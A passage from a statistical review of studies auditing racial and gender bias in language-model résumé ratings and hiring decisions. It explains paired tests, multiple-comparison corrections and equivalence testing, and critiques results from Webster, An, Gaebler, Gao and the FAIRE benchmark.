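The group effect is the racial gap in ratings. The profile effect accounts for differences in applicant strength, and the name effect accounts for differences between names within a group, such as Lakisha scoring differently from other Black names. If every profile appears under every name, the group effect equals the simple difference in averages. The regression is more useful when the design is uneven, as in the side test where Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally gave Black names the weaker applications. It also keeps one name's unusual ratings from being mistaken for a group difference. In their main hiring test, ratings hardly differed between names within each group, and leaving out any single name or profile changed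 the main estimates by no more than 0.02 standard deviations.

Repeated ratings of one prompt resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of ratings of different prompts. Statisticians call such related ratings a cluster. If each cluster has m ratings with a correlation of ρ, then

*effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

If ten prompts are each rated ten times, and ratings of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.9, the 100 ratings carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. Clustered standard errors account for this correlation. A researcher who ignores it may mistake a chance result for a reliable one.

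Yes-or-no answers need a different calculation, such as McNemar's test, which uses only the profiles whose outcome changes with the name. Suppose a model decides on 100 profiles, each under a White name and a Black name. It accepts 60 under both names, rejects 25 under both, accepts 12 only under the White name and accepts 3 only under the Black name. If names made no systematic difference, each of the 15 profiles whose outcome changed would be equally likely to be the one accepted under the White name or the one accepted under the Black name, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is the p-value, and researchers usually treat anything under 5% as statistically significant. Someone who ignored the pairing and compared 72 acceptances out of 100 with 63 out of 100 would get a p-value of about 17% and miss the effect.

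Yashwant and colleagues, who tested cues such as sex, age and disability but not race, note that standard fairness software loses statistical power because it ignores pairing. For paired scores they use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. The usual version drops pairs with equal scores, so in the six-pair example it would use only one applicant's scores.

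Testing many groups, jobs and models makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to 36 planned comparisons. Their estimate for Black names in hiring was +0.047 points on a 5-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This result would have been significant as a single test, but it was not significant after the correction.

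### When can a study say that there is no gap?

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the study was too small. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings was 0.023 points, so their study had 80% power to detect a gap of about 0.064 points. It would have missed a gap of 0.03 points more often than not.

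An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter, and the researcher chooses that size in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran chose 0.090 points, the advantage for Black claimants in an earlier study of charitable aid. The result passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.090 and +0.090. Their interval reached 0.084, so they could exclude a gap as large as the one in the earlier study.

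This result is compatible with a small advantage for Black names, and the same data would have failed the test with a limit of 0.05. The interval also leaves out variation between runs, as the researchers acknowledge. Another way to check a null result is to plant a disparity of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it.

### How a six-point difference became a Cohen's d of 6.9

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested 13 versions of eight chatbot services, using the free accounts that a hiring manager might use. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were current in mid-2025 and now have newer successors. Each version rated three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100: one from a strong candidate for finance director, one from a reasonable candidate for HR manager and one from a weak candidate for head of a fraud division. Three experienced recruiters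 had ranked the résumés in that order.

The names signalled Black, Hispanic or White men and women, and every model matched them to the intended groups. Webster submitted each named résumé three times and a nameless version six times, always in a new chat. The text mentions 18 names, but the appendix lists 24 first names and the sample sizes are consistent with 24. With 24 names, each group has 12 ratings per résumé.

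The faster version of Mistral's LeChat showed the largest effect. It rated the HR résumé without a name 91.3 on average and the versions with White men's names 6.3 points lower, for a Cohen's d of 6.9. The scores for the résumé without a name had a standard deviation of only 1.6, and the published figures are consistent with all 12 ratings of White men being exactly 85. Dividing the 6.3-point difference by a spread of about 0.9 gives the d of 6.9.

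Webster explains that near-identical scores can inflate d in this way. The spread here comes mostly from repeated ratings of one résumé, whereas in a study with many profiles it also includes differences between applicants. A d of 6.9 therefore can't be compared with a d of 0.04 from such a study, or even with other d values in the same paper. A 1.0-point rise for Black women from one DeepSeek model and an 18.8-point fall for Black men from one Gemini model both have a d of 1.3. In all these cases, the change in points is more informative than d.

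The 6.3 points are also a difference from the original, not a racial gap. LeChat lowered the HR score for all six groups, but Black men scored 2.5 points above White men, and Black women 0.1 above White women. On the fraud résumé, the faster Gemini model rated every group between 8 and 24 points below the nameless version. It rated Black men 2.6 points above White men, but Black women 12.5 points below White women. Race and gender have to be examined together here because averaging over men and women would hide that the racial gap has opposite directions for the two.

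Webster found no consistent direction of bias across models and jobs. For example, Claude tended to score named résumés higher than nameless ones, while the faster Gemini model often scored them lower. The Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold at 0.28% to account for 18 comparisons within each model, but across the 13 model versions there are up to 234 comparisons. Even with no real effects, about 0.65 of them would pass that threshold on average, and about 12 would pass the uncorrected 5% threshold that the paper uses for its exploratory findings. Each job also had only one résumé, so the results can't separate the effect of the occupation from that of the candidate's quality.

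A second experiment tested whether the models could assess applicants' suitability at all. The faster version of Grok had shown no racial gap on the finance and HR résumés, giving every version an average score of 92. It also gave the fraud candidate 92 for the HR job. Webster then submitted a restaurant worker's résumé for a finance director job. Grok rated it 15, but the rating rose to 92 when the same career was described with misplaced finance jargon, including conversations overheard while waiting tables. A racial gap of zero is weak evidence of fairness if the model's ratings don't separate suitable applicants from unsuitable ones.

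## Which groups do the ratings favour, and has that changed?

Most language models released since 2024 seem to rate applicants with Black-sounding names about as highly as those with White-sounding names, or slightly higher. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal, because the oldest of the 14 models they tested, GPT-3.5, favoured White names. Two other large studies tested a model called GPT-3.5 and got different results. An and colleagues found that it scored Black men below White men but Black women above White women, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated Black applicants above White ones overall. Whether the direction of the bias has changed over time depends on why these results differ.

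### Invented résumés for entry-level jobs

An and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 in their 2024 preprint, and added four more models in the version that the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. Their 361,000 invented résumés list a name, work experience, education and skills, for applicants in California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas. In the main test, the instruction gave the job title and little else, to imitate an untrained recruiter who doesn't know the position well. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100, with these averages relative to White men:

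| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White names | +0.223 | 0 |
| Black names | +0.379 | −0.303 |
| Black minus White | +0.156 | −0.303 |

The racial gap has opposite signs for women and men, so averaging over both nearly cancels it. The combined gap is −0.074 points, which is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, but each group's difference from White men is significant at the 0.1% level. A researcher who ignored gender would have concluded that GPT-3.5 showed little racial bias. Gender had a larger effect than race. Women scored 0.452 points higher than men on average, and Black women scored 0.682 points higher than Black men.

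An and colleagues checked whether a few unusual résumés or jobs produced this pattern. In more than 99% of 500 random subsamples, each containing a fifth of the résumés, the advantage of Black women over White men exceeded 0.20 points. Black men scored lower both in jobs that employ relatively many Black workers and in jobs that employ few. When the prompt contained a full job advertisement, including an equal-opportunity statement in it made no difference. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they can't show whether GPT-3.5 would respond the same way to another set of names or to longer and messier résumés.

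The penalty for Black men seemed larger in Florida, Georgia and Texas, which An and colleagues class as Republican states, than in California and New York, which they class as Democratic. They base this on the 2020 presidential election, but Joe Biden, the Democrat, won Georgia that year. They treat the difference as only suggestive, since five states are too few to separate politics from other differences between them.

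### How −0.303 points becomes 1.4 percentage points

To see what the scores would mean for hiring, An and colleagues tried six thresholds from 60 to 85. About 35% of all résumés scored at least 80. At that threshold, the pass rate for Black men was 1.4 percentage points lower than for similarly qualified White men, while the rate was 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.7 points higher for Black women.

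The figure of 1.4 points comes from a separate regression on which résumés pass, but arithmetic connects it to the gap of −0.303. GPT-3.5's most common scores are multiples of five. Suppose that all of them are. An applicant with a score of 80 has then reached 16 of the 20 possible thresholds (5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100), and 16 × 5 = 80. The same is true of any other multiple of five, so for a whole group

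*average score = 5 × (share scoring at least 5 + share scoring at least 10 + … + share scoring at least 100)*

The gap in average scores is therefore five times the sum of the gaps in pass rates. Dividing −0.303 by 5 gives about −0.061, so the pass-rate gaps for Black men add up to about −6.1 percentage points over the 20 thresholds. The threshold of 80 contributes 1.4 of those points, and the other 19 contribute 4.7. In the simplest case, the name lowers some Black men's scores by exactly one five-point step and doesn't change the others. About 6 in every 100 would then drop a step, and between one and two of those 6 would fail because they drop from 80 to 75.

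The gap in pass rates can favour different groups at different thresholds, so a model can give Black applicants a higher average score and still pass fewer of them at one threshold. This makes it harder to compare studies of ratings with studies of yes-or-no answers, because a yes-or-no decision resembles a rating with one threshold that the researcher can't see.

### Do the other four models agree?

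The four models in the published version are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues write that all five models scored women higher and that "most" scored Black men lower than White men. Later in the article, they make the stronger claim that both patterns are consistent across all five models. The only group differences they quote in it are for GPT-3.5.

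In the abstract of their journal article, An and colleagues write that "many models are biased against black male candidates", a weaker claim than "most". They add that the biases vary in direction and size across groups, and put the differences in hiring probability at about 1 to 3 percentage points. The weaker claim is safer to rely on. But if "most" means at least three of the five models, including GPT-3.5, then at least two models from 2024 also scored Black men lower.

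### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gaebler and colleagues started from real applications to a Texas school district, which were longer and more varied than An and colleagues' invented résumés. The 801 applicants were 45% Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic. Each application had eight versions, so a full run has 6,408 applications per model. The preprint covers eight models. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), adds GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a total of 11.

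The models had more to do than in An and colleagues' test. Each model read a job description, the applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. It then wrote a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rated their professionalism, experience and fit, and finally gave the 1-to-5 hiring recommendation that Gaebler and colleagues analysed.

The models slightly favoured women over men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The charts in the paper's supplemental material show differences of at most about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. If a school district had hired everyone rated above a given threshold, hiring rates would have differed between groups by a few percentage points. These gaps were widest at the highest thresholds, where few applicants pass and a one-point change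 in rating matters most.

Two models from Mistral showed smaller gaps than the others in the preprint. One of them, Mixtral 8x7B, failed to return a usable rating in 25.7% of cases, and it failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian versions than for White ones. Its remaining ratings therefore don't cover exactly the same applications for each group, so its results deserve less weight.

GPT-3.5 still rated minority applicants higher when Gaebler and colleagues replaced the district's name and location with those of a mostly White district in West Virginia. They made this change because the models might have recognised the original district, which is especially diverse, and favoured minority teachers for that reason. The result also held when GPT-3.5 was given only the résumé, and when it rated applicants without writing a summary first. Allowing for differences between individual names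 barely changed the estimates. But they tested the prompt changes only on GPT-3.5, which they chose because its gaps were about average, and every application was for a teaching job.

### Yes-or-no decisions from 14 models

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 entry-level job postings from firms like those in Kline and colleagues' experiment on employers, and created four pairs of applicant profiles for each. A model saw the firm, job title, location and posting date, along with one applicant's education and work history, which is much less information than a full application contains. It could answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone screening. Gao and colleagues also switched off the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's newer models can do before they answer.

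GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White-named profile in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named profile in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The table shows the gap as Black minus White, so a positive number means the model favoured Black names. The paper uses the opposite sign.

| Model | Released | Answered yes | Yes to White name only | Yes to Black name only | Racial gap, in points (95% interval) |
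|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | −2.12 (−2.43 to −1.82) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | +0.35 (−0.02 to +0.73) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | +0.61 (+0.35 to +0.87) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | +3.01 (+2.51 to +3.50) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | +0.16 (−0.07 to +0.40) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | +0.37 (+0.01 to +0.73) |
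| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | +0.16 (−0.27 to +0.61) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | +1.04 (+0.66 to +1.42) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | 404 | 571 | +0.70 (+0.44 to +0.94) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | 786 | 881 | +0.40 (+0.07 to +0.75) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | +1.04 (+0.73 to +1.32) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | +0.14 (−0.21 to +0.48) |
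| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | +0.67 (+0.47 to +0.87) |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | +1.60 (+1.29 to +1.91) |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early.)

All 13 later models favour Black names, but only seven do so reliably. Of the other six, four have intervals that include zero. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast narrowly exclude it, but neither gap is significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. The remaining model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favours White names.

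GPT-3.5-turbo's gap between White and Black names equals the average gap among human employers in percentage points, but is smaller relative to the share of profiles accepted. Gao and colleagues write that the model's gap exceeds the employers', but they use a misquoted benchmark of 1.6 points instead of the average of 2.1. GPT-3.5-turbo also accepted 91% of profiles, while Kline and colleagues' employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants. The gap is therefore about 2% of the model's acceptance rate for Black names, compared with about 9% of the employers' contact rate. Because the model accepted most profiles, the names mainly affected which ones it rejected. It turned down about 10% of Black-named profiles and 8% of White-named ones.

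A model with a gap near zero may still have responded to the names. GPT-oss-120b accepted only 13% of profiles. In more than 40% of the pairs where it accepted the White-named applicant, it rejected the otherwise identical Black-named one, but it did the reverse just as often, so neither group lost out overall. Some of these differences may be random variation, which a temperature of 0 doesn't always eliminate.

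GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in a companion test of gender that used the same instruction. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 48% to 57%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 42% to 35%. Gao and colleagues don't explain these shifts, which suggest that something besides the names changed between the tests. The shifts don't create a racial gap by themselves, because each comparison by race was made within a single test.

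Gao and colleagues tested only cheaper, faster or freely downloadable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, not the flagships, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of each period. The results are still relevant, because an employer with thousands of applications might well pick a cheap model.

### Did the direction reverse between model generations?

The claim of a reversal needs a reliable starting point, and Gao and colleagues have only one model from 2023. The three studies disagree about that model:

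| Study | GPT-3.5 version | Task | Black compared with White | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | "GPT-3.5" | Score from 0 to 100, invented résumés | Men −0.303 points, women +0.156 | +0.452 points |
| Gaebler and colleagues | January 2024 | Rating from 1 to 5, real teaching applications | Higher | Higher |
| Gao and colleagues | "GPT-3.5-turbo", dated May 2023 | Yes or no, short invented profiles | 2.12 percentage points lower | 1.92 percentage points lower |

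The gender results are the clearest sign of a problem. An and colleagues' mixed racial result could be consistent with a small overall preference for White names, but GPT-3.5 favoured women in both studies that asked for ratings and men in the study that asked for yes or no. If the two rating studies are right about their own tests, it is false to say in general that GPT-3.5 favoured men and later models favour women. The parallel claim about race is based on the same runs.

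The three studies may not have tested the same version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI updated the model several times without changing its name, and only Gaebler and colleagues report an exact version. Perhaps a version from 2023 favoured White men, and OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour by January 2024. The reversal would then be real and would have happened within the lifetime of GPT-3.5. But Gao and colleagues ran their tests years later through commercial services, where a request for "GPT-3.5-turbo" can lead to a newer version than its original release date suggests. Running all three tests on one dated version would show whether the results differed because of the version or the test.

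The studies may disagree because they use different tests. In Gao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected only 9% of profiles, so the gap between groups comes from the weakest applicants or those the model treated as least suitable. An average rating covers applicants of every strength, so a group can do worse near the bottom of the scale and still do better on average. The studies also use different names, jobs and application lengths, any of which could affect the results.

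Results from other models, both older and newer, complicate this history. Four of the 11 models that Gaebler and colleagues tested (Claude 2, Claude Instant and the two from Mistral) date from 2023, and they report no general preference for White applicants in any of the four. An and colleagues found lower scores for Black men in most of the five models they tested, four of which date from 2024. Gaebler and colleagues noted in their preprint that other researchers disagreed about the direction of the bias. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had reported disparities like those in Gaebler's study, while Veldanda and colleagues (2023) and Haim and colleagues (2024) had reported the opposite. (Gao and colleagues describe Veldanda's result as no detectable bias.) The Tamkin, Veldanda and Haim papers appeared within about five months of one another, so a change between model generations is unlikely to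 explain why they disagree.

Gao and colleagues also suggest that models moved first towards minority names and then towards neutrality as training methods matured. They base this on OpenAI's models, where the gap went from −2.12 points to +0.61 and then to +0.14. The other models in their table don't show this trend. Three of the four models from 2026 reliably favour Black names, and GLM-5.1, the newest, has the second-largest gap in that direction. The two Llama models, released four months apart, have gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, but they also differ almost ninefold in size, so comparing them can't separate the effect of time from that of scale.

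Models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, but this pattern depends on the same single model as the reversal, GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with results for both, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.07, effectively zero. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for the shared change in post-training to which Gao and colleagues attribute it.

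### What the studies jointly support

The three studies agree much more on the size of the gaps than on their direction. Simulated hiring or acceptance rates mostly differ between racial groups by zero to about 3 percentage points in An and colleagues' and Gao and colleagues' results, and by a few points in Gaebler and colleagues'. None found a model that rejects most Black applicants while accepting equally qualified White ones. Gaps this small can easily reverse when the researcher changes the instruction, the applications or the threshold.

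There is stronger evidence about which groups recent models favour than about whether this has changed. Gao and colleagues found no reliable preference for White names in any of 13 models released since 2024, and two other studies found a preference for Black people over White people. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, read short biographies and answered yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 were more likely to call someone hireable under a Black name than under a White one, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The average difference between Arab and White names was 7.6 points, in favour of Arab names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports larger differences of up to 12% in interview rates, consistently in favour of Black candidates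 over White ones, when the prompt included realistic details such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%.

Much of this recent evidence comes from decisions rather than numerical ratings. In 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran had models rate applicants from 1 to 5 and found no significant gap for Black names. Models that favour Black names in yes-or-no answers may therefore not favour them in ratings.

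A model can favour a group on hiring and still rate it lower on other traits. The 19 models that called Black-named people more hireable were also, with one exception, less likely to call them self-disciplined, by 6.0 points on average. They were slightly less likely to call them warm. An employer who adds up a model's scores for several traits could therefore get a different racial gap from one who asks only whether to hire.

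There is less evidence on Hispanic and Asian applicants. Only one of the three main studies, by Gaebler and colleagues, included them, and it found that they had the same moderate advantage over White applicants as Black applicants did. The other two, by An and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, compared only Black and White names, so any claim about a change over time is limited to those two groups.

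The evidence supports a narrower claim of a reversal. Under one yes-or-no instruction, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, and 13 later models either favoured Black names or showed no reliable gap. This is consistent with a change in how companies train their models, but it doesn't show that 2023 models in general favoured White applicants, or that ratings changed in the same way.

It is also unclear whether the newer models' preference for Black names extends to Black men. Gao and colleagues publish one racial gap per model, averaged over men and women, and An and colleagues' results show that such an average can hide a penalty for Black men. To test for gender bias, Gao and colleagues had 13 of the models judge profiles of Black men, Black women, White men and White women separately, so they could calculate the racial gap among men from answers they already have.

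## What did a ten-occupation test show for HR, teaching and finance?

Most of the results so far average over many jobs or cover only one. *FAIRE*, a benchmark that Athena Wen and five colleagues released on 2 April 2025, gives separate ratings for ten occupations. Its headline figures suggest large racial effects in HR and finance. Most of these effects shrink or disappear when you compare each group's résumés with the White versions of the same résumés instead of the unedited originals. One large gap remains, for Llama 3.3 70B in finance, and it looks more like a fault in the experiment than racial bias.

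### How the test produced its ratings

Wen and colleagues started with real résumés in HR, IT, teaching, business development, healthcare, agriculture, sales, cooking, finance and engineering. They made Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White versions, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B rate them. All five date from 2024, and their makers have since released newer generations.

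The model received a job description and one résumé, and scored the résumé from 1 to 5 on five criteria: relevance to the role, significance of the experience, relevance of the skills, past achievements, and "cultural fit and personal traits". The prompt defined each score for each criterion, and the model returned only the numbers.

The samples seem to have been very small. Every average for HR and teaching is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be with 50 scores, and the finance averages are consistent with 45 scores. At five scores per résumé, that would be ten résumés each in HR and teaching and nine in finance. One extra point on one criterion for one résumé would then raise the HR average by 0.02.

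The unedited résumés also scored high, averaging between 4.0 and 4.7 in every occupation. Llama's average for the HR résumés was 4.70, so a racial cue could raise it by at most 0.30 but lower it by up to 3.70. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in their Singapore test by having a model write résumés with small weaknesses, such as one missing secondary skill.

Wen and colleagues signalled race in two ways, one of which was a name. For names they cite New York City's *Popular Baby Names* (2020), which uses birth registrations to rank first names by how common they are within each ethnic group. A name can be common in a group without being distinctive of it. The records also cover only four groups, according to the documentation of the *nyc_babynames_df* dataset, and Native American is not one of them, so the Native American names must have come from somewhere else.

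The paper's sample names vary in how clearly they signal a group. In Ryan Wang, only the surname signals one. Benjamin Brown, the White example, could easily be a Black American's name. Eniola Yeboah, the Black example, suggests a West African family.

The other cue, which the paper calls "racial experience", was text linking the applicant's work to a racial group. In the published example, the applicant supports Black, Asian or White students instead of "students in STEM fields". The example pairs each edited sentence with a name, so these versions may contain both cues.

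### Comparing each group with White applicants

Two of the headline results are a rise of 0.32 points in GPT-4o's ratings of Asian applicants for HR jobs and a fall of 0.55 points in Llama's ratings for finance. Both are differences from the original, not racial gaps, but the appendix also lists the scores of the White versions, so anyone can work out the gaps:

| Model and job | Cue | Original | Asian | White | Asian minus original | Asian minus White |
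|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HR | Experience text | 4.20 | 4.52 | 4.22 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o, HR | Name | 4.20 | 4.22 | 4.30 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, finance | Experience text | 4.56 | 3.96 | 4.00 | −0.60 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, finance | Name | 4.56 | 3.98 | 4.56 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

(The detailed finance figures for Llama include no −0.55. The nearest are −0.54 for Black names and −0.56 for White experience text.)

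GPT-4o did rate the Asian versions above the White ones in HR, but only with experience text. With names, it rated them slightly lower. Across all ten occupations, it rated the Asian versions an average of 0.31 points above the White ones with experience text and 0.03 below them with names. In HR with experience text, the other four models all rated the Asian versions between 0.06 and 0.16 points below the White ones.

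Llama showed the opposite pattern in finance. Only the Asian version fell with names, while the Asian and White versions fell by nearly the same amount with experience text, leaving almost no racial gap.

The paper's significance tests have the same weakness as its headlines. Each test compares a group's ten occupational averages with those for the unedited résumés. GPT-4o rated applicants with White, Black, Hispanic and Native American names significantly higher than the originals (p = 0.013 for White names). Llama rated White, Asian, Black and Hispanic experience text significantly lower (p = 0.002 for White text). Because each model's ratings shifted in the same direction for nearly every group, these tests mostly detect the effect of editing rather than racial bias.

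The same test gives a clearer answer for the difference between Asian and White versions. For GPT-4o, the t-statistic is 8.6 with experience text and −1.5 with names. With ten occupations, a t-statistic beyond about ±2.3 is significant at the 5% level, so only the result for experience text is significant.

### Is Llama's finance gap real?

A fall of 0.58 points on a five-point scale would matter a great deal to Asian applicants for finance jobs. But Llama's ratings have an odd pattern across the two cues. This table shows the differences from the original for six of the ten occupations:

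| Version | IT | HR | Teaching | Finance | Sales | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian name | −0.04 | −0.32 | −0.16 | −0.58 | −0.74 | −0.77 |
| Black name | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.54 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| Native American name | +0.04 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.75 |
| Asian text | −0.04 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.60 | −0.72 | −0.77 |
| Black text | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.52 | −0.72 | −0.77 |
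| Hispanic text | −0.06 | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.45 | −0.78 | −0.65 |
| White text | −0.04 | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.56 | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| Hispanic name | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| White name | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Native American text | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.02 |

Ratings for the first seven versions all fell sharply in finance, sales and engineering and hardly changed in IT. Ratings for the last three never changed by more than 0.08 points in any of the ten occupations. The drops were concentrated in the same occupations even when versions used different groups and different cues. For example, the changes for Asian names and for White experience text have a correlation of 0.97 across the ten occupations.

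Racial bias is a poor explanation for this, because Llama would have to penalise White applicants only for their experience and Native American applicants only for their names. A simpler explanation is that the first seven versions came from one run and the last three from another, and that something besides race changed between the runs, possibly a setting, the service that hosted the model or the set of résumés. This is an inference from the pattern of the numbers, and the tables can't confirm it.

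Other numbers in the paper add to the suspicion. The summary gives Llama's average for the unedited résumés as 4.76, but the ten occupational averages in the appendix have a mean of about 4.55, and the highest is 4.70, so no weighting of the occupations could produce 4.76. Llama's average for unedited sales résumés is 4.28 in the race tests and 4.66 in one of the gender tests.

Some rows also seem to be listed under the wrong model. In the table for experience text, the unedited résumés have identical averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku in all ten occupations, which is very unlikely for two different models. The table for names lists different averages for Sonnet, and using those reduces the average fall for White experience text from 0.12 points to 0.05. In one gender test, GPT-4o-mini's scores for men and women match GPT-4o's in every occupation.

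Scores differ between runs often enough to make the explanation plausible. Webster submitted the same résumés to 13 chatbot versions in three successive batches. Scores shifted significantly between batches in 13 of 39 combinations of chatbot and résumé, when chance alone would produce about two. The largest shift was 9.1 points out of 100. Webster completed each batch for every name before starting the next, so these shifts affected all groups. If a researcher runs the prompts for one racial group on Monday and those for another on Thursday, the same kind of shift will look like a racial gap.

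A much larger test of the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, also counts against a real effect. Gao and colleagues found no reliable gap between Black and White names in the model's decisions on 24,024 pairs of profiles. Applicants with Black names scored 0.54 points lower than those with White names in the finance ratings, and a penalty of that size should have shown up in so many decisions. The comparison isn't exact, because Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on short profiles for entry-level jobs.

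### What "racial experience" text changes

The experience text changes what the applicant has done, which is a more basic problem than how Wen and colleagues ran the test. The prompt asks the model to rate the significance of the applicant's experience, and a programme for Asian students is different from one for all students. An applicant who helps a group also isn't necessarily a member of it.

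The White version is the hardest to interpret. Programmes that support Black or Native American students in science are common in the United States, but many readers would find a programme for White students strange or exclusionary. A lower score for the White text might therefore reflect disapproval of the programme, which would create or widen a gap in favour of the other groups even if the model ignored the applicant's own race.

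Other researchers have written this kind of cue differently. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) had a model invent activities to suit each applicant's name. In one of its examples, Latoya Williams mentors at Black Girls Code and Heather Williams at Girls Who Code. The White version sounds natural because it doesn't mention race, but the two applicants now volunteer for different organisations. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes résumés that signal race through membership of Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity. This gives direct information about the applicant, but it also adds an achievement that the other version may lack.

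A neutral baseline résumé is hard to write because almost any specific language, activity or hobby would carry some social or cultural association. Tan and colleagues therefore removed that whole section from their baseline résumés, which made them shorter than every version they were compared with. To measure a racial gap, it is better to compare several racial versions of equal length and test whether readers find the activities equally impressive.

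GPT-4o may have rated Asian experience text higher because it associates Asian applicants, or work with Asian students, with high performance. A difference between runs could also explain the higher ratings, since the Asian versions rose in all ten occupations while the Black, Hispanic and Native American versions stayed much closer to the White ones. The result with names makes a general preference for Asian applicants the least likely explanation, unless GPT-4o failed to connect the names with the group.

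### Cultural fit and skills

Wen and colleagues found larger shifts on cultural fit than on skills. A plausible reason is that a model can check the skills on a résumé against the job description, but the prompt doesn't separately describe the company's culture. The model has to guess at cultural fit from what the prompt calls the candidate's "background and personal traits", a phrase that could easily lead it to consider identity.

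But vague criteria also tend to produce noisier scores, and noise makes shifts larger for every group, so a larger shift from the original doesn't show that racial bias enters through cultural fit. Showing that would require the gap between each group and the White versions to be larger on cultural fit than on skills, by more than the variation between repeated runs.

Cultural fit alone also can't explain the headline results. If the averages weight each criterion equally, a rise of 0.32 means the five scores on each résumé went up by a total of 1.6 points on average. For cultural fit alone to produce that rise, GPT-4o would have had to start from an average of 3.4 or lower on that criterion and then give the Asian versions nearly perfect scores. Llama's fall of 0.60 for Asian text in finance would require a three-point drop on that one criterion. The scores for skills, relevance or achievements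 must have changed too, although the edits left the applicant's qualifications almost unchanged.

### A ranking test that names the races

Wen and colleagues also had the models rank five résumés for an IT job. They told the models that each résumé had a different race label and required them to answer with a list of races in order, which is close to asking them to rank the races themselves.

All five models ranked the Native American résumés last on average, with mean positions from 3.4 to 4.3, where 3 is the middle. When the models scored IT résumés one at a time with names, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the Native American versions below the White ones. GPT-4o-mini, which gave the Native American résumés the worst mean position of any model, scored them 0.02 points higher than the White versions. The ranking could also reflect the order in which the résumés appeared, if that order stayed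 the same.

### The gaps in the three occupations

Names are the better of the two cues for testing for bias in HR, teaching and finance, because changing them leaves the applicant's work unchanged. The racial gaps below are calculated from the published averages for the name cue. A negative number means the group scored below White applicants.

| Job | Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
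|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR | GPT-4o | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| HR | GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| HR | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
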